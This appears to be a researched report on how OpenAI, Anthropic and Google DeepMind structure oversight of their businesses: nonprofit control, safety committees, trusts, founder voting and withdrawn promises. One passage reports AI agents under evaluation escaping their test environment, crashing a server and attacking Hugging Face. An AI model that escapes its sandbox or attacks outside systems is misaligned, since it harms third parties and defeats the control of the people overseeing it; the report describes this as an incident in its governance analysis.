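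An AI company that could pay for its own computing power would be in a position much more like Novo Nordisk's. It would also have to keep its debt low enough to survive several bad years, as the Danish companies tend to do, so it would probably grow more slowly than its rivals.

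## Has OpenAI's nonprofit control survived its restructurings?

OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, and one of its committees can stop that company from releasing a model. To that extent, its control has survived. But the nonprofit no longer manages the business, and it has given up its right to govern AGI and its claim on all profits above a cap. All but two of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

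### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so the law required it to use its assets for its charitable purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised more than its certificate of incorporation required. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that developers would race through the last stage and leave too little time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter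 left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI.

A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and announced that its first backers could receive at most 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and could put the mission before profit. It also kept the right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, quotes Altman's written testimony to the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

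Most of the nonprofit's work moved into the subsidiary. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI was doing more research than before, but the nonprofit became a board with hardly any staff or activity. The board still had the power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but he returned within days.

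### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, would have lost most of their authority over the business because a charity would no longer have controlled it. Only shareholders could have sued the PBC for neglecting its public benefit.

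OpenAI reversed the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her office and by her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Former employees and other critics had also campaigned against the plan. The nonprofit's directors could have rejected the plan from the start, but it changed only under outside pressure.

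The reorganisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table condenses a comparison that Not For Private Gain published the following month.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints its directors and can veto on safety |
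| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the safety veto |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | About 26%, and a warrant for more shares |
| Charter's promise to assist a rival | Kept | Not mentioned | Kept |

The financial exchange is harder to judge than the loss of control. Suppose the old caps limited investors to a combined $1 trillion. Leaving aside its stake of about 2 per cent, the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors reached that limit, and everything after that. It now receives 26 per cent of all returns. If OpenAI eventually returns $800 billion to its owners, the nonprofit gets $208 billion under the new terms and would have got almost nothing under the old. If OpenAI returns $5 trillion,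 the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion, not counting any shares from the warrant. It would get the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI returned about $1.35 trillion.

The nonprofit therefore gets more money if OpenAI does well, but probably less if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case the caps were meant for. The warrant reduces that loss by giving the nonprofit more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has disclosed neither the full terms of the caps nor the size of the warrant, so outsiders can't calculate the break-even point. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, and then decided not to object.

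### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents contain nearly the same commitments, but the memorandum is the fuller public text.

The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders do so too, by a two-thirds vote, for up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share votes and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26 per cent, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. Investors could therefore remove a director who costs them money, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

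Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation instead requires them to consider only the mission. If two more months of testing would cost $2 billion in sales, a director must ignore what shareholders would lose. She might still argue that the lost revenue would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that this would be worse for humanity. Money can come back into the decision that way, and a court would struggle to tell whether she believed the argument or just found it convenient.

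The agreements don't precisely define safety and security issues, except to include everything the Foundation's safety committee decides. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. Releasing a model that can write computer viruses clearly counts as a safety and security issue, but lobbying against a safety law may not.

**The power to halt releases.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that, under OpenAI's published framework for assessing dangerous models, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision and halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

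The committee's approval right rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. Nearly the same people direct both, so they could easily agree to rewrite it. California reduces this risk by requiring the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, merges, sells material assets or creates new shares that carry votes for directors. The list doesn't mention licensing the company's models, although the fuller legal documents may.

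The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Notice is weaker than the approval that Danish foundations need from a public authority, because an attorney general who objects still has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. But three weeks may be enough to ask a judge to stop a transaction before it closes.

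California's agreement has no end date. Only the attorney general and OpenAI together can terminate it, in writing, so a future attorney general who thought it unnecessary could agree to release OpenAI from it. Several of the Foundation's powers last only "so long as the NFP [the nonprofit] holds Class N Common Stock", and the Foundation's board can give up those shares. The list of events that require 21 days' notice does not include surrendering the shares, though doing so would presumably count as a change of control.

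Other commitments concern supervision. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't require of a PBC. It must lend staff and technology to the Foundation for free, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, some of it from the company's own chief compliance officer.

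The company must also publish the Charter as the principles it will follow in carrying out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain argues that the Charter's promise to assist a rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear. The attorneys general could probably object if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but making it stop competing would be much harder. OpenAI has said little about how it would apply the promise, even though Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have something he would call AGI by the end of the year.

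### Did the mission lose the word "safely"?

The reference to safety disappeared from the mission statement in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, but no binding document appears to have changed. A charity describes its mission in a tax return, but it can change its legal purpose only by amending its certificate. In the California agreement, OpenAI confirmed that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate would not change in the recapitalisation and that the company would adopt an identical one. The Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Five months later, the Foundation's chair used the short form of the mission, which does not mention safety, in a public statement (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

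OpenAI's binding safety duties became more specific in the same period, because the company's certificate now included the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions. The mission's wording still matters, because a director who may consider only whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" could decide in good faith that an early release helps more people than it endangers. The word "safely" would have made that conclusion harder to defend. The Charter's section on long-term safety also makes it somewhat harder to defend, but has less legal force.

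### Nearly the same people on both boards

When the company needs the Foundation's approval, mostly the same people make the request and decide on it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only director in September 2026 who did not sit on both boards. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI's website features as a customer. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which business relationships compromise a director's independence.

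Directors who sit on both boards know the business well and can act quickly in an emergency. Ellen Aprill, a retired tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This satisfies Delaware's version of the commitment, which required two directors who were not on the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director",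 which could mean that someone already on both boards in 2025 had to leave the company's board. An outsider with Christiano's expertise may well be more useful than a director who has just left that board, but his appointment left all the shared directors in place.

### How the safety committee has used its power

Kolter has given the best evidence that the committee's veto is real. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. He didn't say publicly what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The committee is older than the recapitalisation, so either delay may have happened under the previous structure.

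A harder test came two months later, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

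The events don't establish that the company breached its duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, though Not For Private Gain lists it as potentially in breach. The duty applies to directors, and engineers can misjudge a warning without any director having weighed it against revenue. The incident does raise the question of how much the committee knew. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so the decision to resume the tests fell within its remit, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee beforehand. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

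The committee consists of part-time directors, and there was no public sign by September that it had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified in the same lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. Still, a committee that relies on the company for its information will mostly learn about problems the company has already noticed.

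### The critics' verdict and OpenAI's reply

Not For Private Gain considers the recapitalisation contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, though much better than the December 2024 plan. It argues that OpenAI created a business in 2019 to fund its mission and has since given that business a claim of its own. The nonprofit once controlled every decision and could have chosen not to sell AGI. It now controls a narrower set of decisions, through people who also owe duties to a company with other shareholders.

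In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general in response to a petition against its plans. It said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", and that its plans would help ensure that the technology benefits everyone. OpenAI has since argued that the Foundation's stake and warrant make the Foundation the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

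The attorneys general did not fully adopt either position. They probably did not think the recapitalisation was plainly illegal, since they let it go ahead, but they also demanded commitments that would have been unnecessary if OpenAI's original plan had protected the mission. OpenAI has been less forthcoming about how the Foundation will stay independent. It did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked about safeguards, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

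The critics' check of the agreements is less damning than their general view. Of the 20 commitments that Not For Private Gain examined in September 2026, it rated five as met and eight as presumably met. It rated none as definitely broken but called three potentially breached: the priority of the mission on safety matters, the resources given to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. It rated OpenAI's protection of teenagers and others as partly compliant and could not yet judge the remaining three, including the commitment on the second Foundation-only director. But "presumably met" often meant that nobody outside OpenAI or the attorneys general's offices could check. For example, the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is not public.

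### $167 billion in assets and $41 million in grants

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest American charity by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held in December.

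That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was, because it received the stake only in late October and can't hand out shares in a private company as easily as cash. It had given far less in 2024, when it made $7.6 million in grants. Most of the 2025 money came from a fund for community organisations, which paid $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported.

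Giving has since grown. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to grant at least $1 billion within a year, and by December had approved that much and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has also pledged $25 billion, without a timetable, for health and protection against AI's risks. The $1 billion is 0.6 per cent of its holdings at the end of 2025. An American private foundation generally has to distribute about 5 per cent of its investment assets a year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Neither this rule nor the limit on business holdings applies to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is not a private foundation.

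Grants are a poor measure of whether the nonprofit controls the company, because a foundation could give away billions and still let the company release anything it liked. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that it is just as important to ask whether OpenAI's product serves humanity.

The Foundation's wealth may even make it a less independent guardian. The October 2025 deal valued the company at about $500 billion, so the warrant pays out only if OpenAI becomes worth roughly $5 trillion by 2040, assuming it issues no new shares. That requires growth of about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when the public needs caution. The Foundation would profit from growth even without the warrant, but the warrant adds a deadline, so a delay in 2039 could cost it much more than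 the same delay in 2027.

### A share listing in 2027

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*. It had hoped to list that year, but in November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December it was working towards a listing in the first half of 2027.

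The delay has left OpenAI more dependent on private investors. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Because investors can refuse to fund losses on that scale, they are in a good position to ask for changes to the Foundation's powers.

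Selling new ordinary shares would dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, which makes it hard for investors to remove the directors it appoints. If the stake fell to 15 per cent, it would take about 78 per cent of the other shares to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, down from 90 per cent now. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares. Weakening the Class N rights would require the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the safety committee's contract with the company, will survive the listing. The contract deserves particular attention in the prospectus because the directors can amend it without a shareholder vote.

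## How is Anthropic's trust meant to outlast its founders?

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so its founders had no charity to put in charge of it. Instead, they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a guardian. The trust elects directors and has almost no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the founders also gave themselves a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. They share control with the trust, and may be able to overrule it, until enough of them have left. The trust should then become the main power at Anthropic.

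### The design of 2023

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that customers and employees can bargain with a company over prices and pay, but people who never deal with the company cannot, even if its products might harm them. Directors have little reason to protect those people, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a director. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already allowed its directors to consider the public, but nobody representing the public could make them do so. Anthropic therefore created the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder".

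The trust is a Delaware purpose trust that holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some directors. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain major steps. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, and because it regarded the trust as an experiment that might need correcting.

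Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Neil Buddy Shah, the head of a global health charity, who still chairs the trust, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust for Anthropic. The lawyers present the short terms as a way for trustees to keep re-evaluating one another, but the terms would also let three trustees drop a colleague within a year for being difficult.

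The trust has the same purpose as the company, so its trustees must see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who wants to replace a director over safety therefore has to give some weight to investors' losses, which OpenAI's directors must ignore on safety questions. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than the OpenAI directors who apply it.

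Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, sue the trustees. They are the only enforcers it names, and they would have a strong motive to sue if the trustees were too hard on investors but would have gained if the trustees were too soft on the company. A trust agreement can rule out any other enforcer, and Anthropic had not published its own when it prepared to list its shares.

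### An override with unpublished terms

The trustees and shareholders can agree to change the trust, but a large enough majority of shareholders can also change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this power "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees. The required majority was meant to grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful.

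Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety commitments on the website AI Lab Watch, focused on this omission in his critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If 51 per cent of shareholders could abolish the trust, it would be little more than an advisory committee.

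AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports the figures from the company's certificate, obtained from the State of Delaware in June 2024. Shareholders could meet the threshold in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Votes needed to change the trust's rights in the certificate | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either a share of each group: | | |
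| founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| stock from the first large funding round (Series A) | Majority | 50% |
| other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or a share of all votes, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

At least 75 per cent of the board also had to agree, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken it, and the trust could have replaced them first if it had enough warning.

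Stein-Perlman called the certificate a small reason for reassurance. Later, in a comment under a copy of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* on the forum LessWrong, he tentatively judged the thresholds very reasonable. He had also worried that the company and its shareholders could subvert the trust through their right to enforce it. Someone independent told him that such a clause is common in Delaware trusts and matters only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let someone he trusted read it.

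That request became more important in 2026. Anthropic amended its certificate that September, before the listing. In the pseudonymous analysis *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. They could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, as one would expect from the Delaware rule that protects a class of shares against amendments that harm it. loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement. Such a mechanism would leave the trust's Class T share untouched and change the trust itself, for example by dissolving it or altering who may serve.

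Some form of override appears to have survived the listing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights. Those votes may be how employees take part in the override.

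The size of the vote now required to override the trust is uncertain, because the 2024 percentages relied partly on preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they list. Suppose an override still took 85 per cent of all general votes. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent, and each of the seven founders has about 1.6 per cent more through personal shares, by Financial Express's figures, which brings their total to about 61 per cent. They would then need about three-fifths of everybody else's votes to override the trust, and nobody could override it without them. Such a threshold would protect the trust well against outside investors, but much less well against the founders.

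### A majority on paper

Under the certificate, the trust would gain the right to elect a board majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition came first, and the trust gained the right in November 2024.

The trust has been slow to use its powers. Stein-Perlman notes that it was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. When Stein-Perlman commented on the delays later that year, the trust had not replaced two of its five trustees, one who left in December 2023 and Christiano, who left in April 2024.

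By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The trust could fill four of them and had filled three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Kreps resigned in May. The trust's appointees could therefore have held a majority on this board only while Kreps and the other three served together, which ended in May at the latest.

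The vacancy mattered because the three directors elected by shareholders could now tie with the trust's three. Under the certificate in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, then, the shareholders' directors could in principle have outvoted the trust's, although the trust had the legal right to a majority. The trustees may have been looking for a particularly good candidate, but leaving the seat empty reduced the trust's power while they searched.

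### The seventh director

Anthropic's prospectus divides its common stock into five classes. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, were for sale. Class N shares, mainly for business partners, have almost no votes. The trust's power now comes from a single Class T share, which it cannot sell, and the founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company called Founder LLC. The Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, however many other shares the company issues.

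Class F and Class A together elect three directors, and according to most accounts, including Stokel-Walker's, the trust elects the other four. But if Head Topics correctly summarised a CTV News report on the filing, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the seventh director.

The founders' expected control of that committee depends partly on the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's voting power. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper carrying a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president, a founder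 and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's right to elect a majority therefore helps a founder sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's deciding candidate.

If the trustees concluded that the chief executive was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, but they could ask the directors to do it and replace any of their own three who refused. That would give them three votes, and a full board needs four. Two of the other directors are Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the trustees would need to persuade one of two people the founders had accepted, either the third director elected with the founders' votes or the seventh director, whom the trustees could not replace without the committee.

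### Who decides what

| Decision | Who normally decides | What the trust can do | What the founders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | The board | Choose three directors freely and nominate a fourth | Elect three directors and influence the choice of the seventh |
| Sell the company | The board, then shareholders | Choose directors who oppose the sale | Approve or defeat it with Class F |
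| Amend the certificate of incorporation | The board, then shareholders | Veto changes that harm its Class T rights | Approve or defeat ordinary amendments |
| End the trust | The trustees together with shareholders, or an override | Refuse its consent | Probably override it if employees join them |
| Release a model | Apparently management, unless the board steps in | Replace directors who fail to step in | Decide as managers, since the chief executive is a founder |

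The structure is strongest against a takeover. A buyer would have to win over a board majority and then the founders, so either group could block a sale. Anthropic warns that its arrangements could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Head Topics, compares this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, whose directors had to choose between accepting a high price and resisting him. A PBC's directors can weigh the public interest against such a price, and ordinary shareholders could not vote out Anthropic's directors for refusing it.

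Sales and mergers need formal votes, but releasing a model doesn't. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to refer a dangerous release to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing, Narasimhan and Liddell, were both chosen by the trust. Through the committee, they could learn early about a dangerous model. But management seems to decide whether to release it, subject to the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

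According to loops, the company must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This partly closes the gap in the earlier example, where a company licenses its weights to a buyer instead of selling itself. The trustees get a warning but no veto, so to stop a transfer they would have to act through the directors before it was completed. In the 2024 certificate, the notice period for a transfer of most of the company's voting power was five calendar days. If the same period applied to a model, the trustees would have five days to meet, understand the deal and persuade or replace directors.

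### What happens as the founders leave

Each founder still in Founder LLC has one vote on how it uses the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore control a majority of Anthropic's general shareholder votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but isn't a member of the LLC.

The voting rule makes it hard for one founder to take over. If Dario Amodei wanted to sell the company and only his sister and one other founder agreed, the other four could vote the whole 50.1 per cent against him. They couldn't do this to a chief executive who held the special share personally. But as members leave, a majority takes fewer people, falling to three when five members remain and two when three remain.

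A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Straits Times reports that the Class F share begins to expire, after a transition period, once two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain.

How long this takes depends on how often founders leave. If each founder independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the five departures needed would take about 22 years on average: (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) / 0.05. At 10 per cent, they would take about 11. A quarrel could make several leave at once, though all seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI. The reference to successors could matter more than the rate of departures. If departing founders can pass on their places, new members could preserve the Class F share after all seven had gone, and Founder LLC would become another self-perpetuating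 board.

After the Class F share expires, the board divides into three groups of similar size, and each director serves for three years. Each year, a new majority of shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors whom shareholders elect. Under Delaware's default rule, they also could not remove a director mid-term without cause. Many large American companies have abandoned such staggered boards because they protect directors from shareholders, but Anthropic wants that protection when it loses the founders' votes.

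As long as the trust keeps its Class T share, shareholders would still elect only a minority of directors, so the staggered terms add fairly little. They would matter much more if the trust were gone too. Suppose shareholders elected all seven directors, in groups of two, two and three. A hostile investor with a majority of the votes would have to win two annual elections to control the board. This would only delay the investor, but it might give the directors a year or so to find another buyer or persuade the investor to accept conditions.

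Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. The Standard reports that even if someone who is not bound by the mission obtained it, directors would have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But a PBC's directors can easily satisfy their general duty to consider the public benefit. If Anthropic lost its founders and its trust, its directors could still pursue the mission, but they would rarely be obliged to unless the company's own provisions demand more than Delaware law does.

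### Two kinds of steward

In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies giving its seven founders more votes than everyone else combined by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Some evidence supports this description. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The founders have also pledged most of their shares to charity. These decisions involved real sacrifices, but they don't prove that the founders are good stewards, because a company that markets itself as careful also gains customers by being careful.

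Founder LLC and the trust also depend on opposite ideas about who makes a good steward. Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, so that money doesn't distort their judgement. A founder who sells too many shares can be removed from Founder LLC, presumably because Anthropic doesn't want to be controlled by people with little left at stake. Each of the seven founders kept about 3.2 per cent of the Class A stock after the listing, which would be worth tens of billions of dollars at the $1.5 trillion valuation the market expected.

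A sensible argument for combining the two is that each can catch the other's typical mistakes if a major decision needs both. Outsiders may be disinterested but fail to understand the technology, while insiders understand it but have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. But as in the earlier example of two vetoes, a second body helps only if it can disagree with the first without losing its position. The founders can refuse the trust's seventh director and probably overrule the trust with the employees' help, while the trust has no similar power over Founder LLC.

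The employees' consent could be a weaker safeguard than it looks. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in large numbers after the board dismissed Altman. If Anthropic's trustees dismissed a popular chief executive, the company's employees might similarly support the founders against the trust, and the override would give their support legal force. But they might instead side with the trustees, because many people join Anthropic for its mission, and a founder who had clearly abandoned it could not count on their votes.

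Having some kind of override is easier to defend than having this one. Trustees who choose their own successors might become incompetent or pursue a private cause, so somebody should be able to remove them. Fried and Reiter defend an investor override for similar reasons, and Morley and colleagues justified the original version as a protection for shareholders. But if the founders and employees now hold the override, most of the people who can remove the trustees are people whose decisions the trustees oversee.

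Critics also question how independent the first five trustees were, since a board that included founders chose them. Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he thinks the founders' involvement might equally have helped to preserve the mission. Somebody has to choose the first members of any such body, as Abbe did when he put a government department in charge of his foundation. That first choice should also matter less over time, because the trustees have since elected their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Both had distinguished careers before they became involved with Anthropic and don't need its approval.

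The trustees' experience is mostly in running large institutions and making public policy. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Their backgrounds may be right for choosing competent directors, but are less suitable if the trustees have to judge management's evidence about a dangerous model. They can request information and resources from the company to help, but the company may withhold them to protect customers' confidences or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

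As far as is publicly known, the trust has not been tested in a dispute with Anthropic's management. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, agreed with management every time, or avoided a fight they expected to lose. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly for Anthropic. Now that the company is listed, outside shareholders would share that cost. They can't vote the trustees out, but they can sell their shares if they dislike the trustees' decision.

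## What became of AI principles that rested on promises alone?

Anthropic's trust holds rights that the company's managers cannot cancel by themselves. Most AI principles have no such backing, so the people who run the company that announced them can withdraw them. Google twice disappointed people who had relied on such promises, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a partial exception because a Nevada statute backed its promise, but its shareholders could remove the company from the statute's coverage.

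### DeepMind's request for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis made it a condition of the sale that Google would keep the laboratory's AI out of weapons.

From late 2015, DeepMind's founders sought something firmer than promises. They reportedly proposed a nine-member board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google's parent company Alphabet and independent outsiders, so that DeepMind and the outsiders could outvote Alphabet. They also prepared to leave with $5 billion of outside capital, including $1 billion from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In mid-2017 they told staff that DeepMind would separate from Google. A few weeks later, Google returned their proposal with many changes.

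DeepMind's talks with Google about its independence ended in 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, mentions that the founders had also suggested a nonprofit legal structure.

Google had a good reason to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and covered its large losses, and its shareholders would have lost control of research they had paid for. DeepMind gained from the arrangement too. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) points out that DeepMind has a parent with plenty of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still looking for money.

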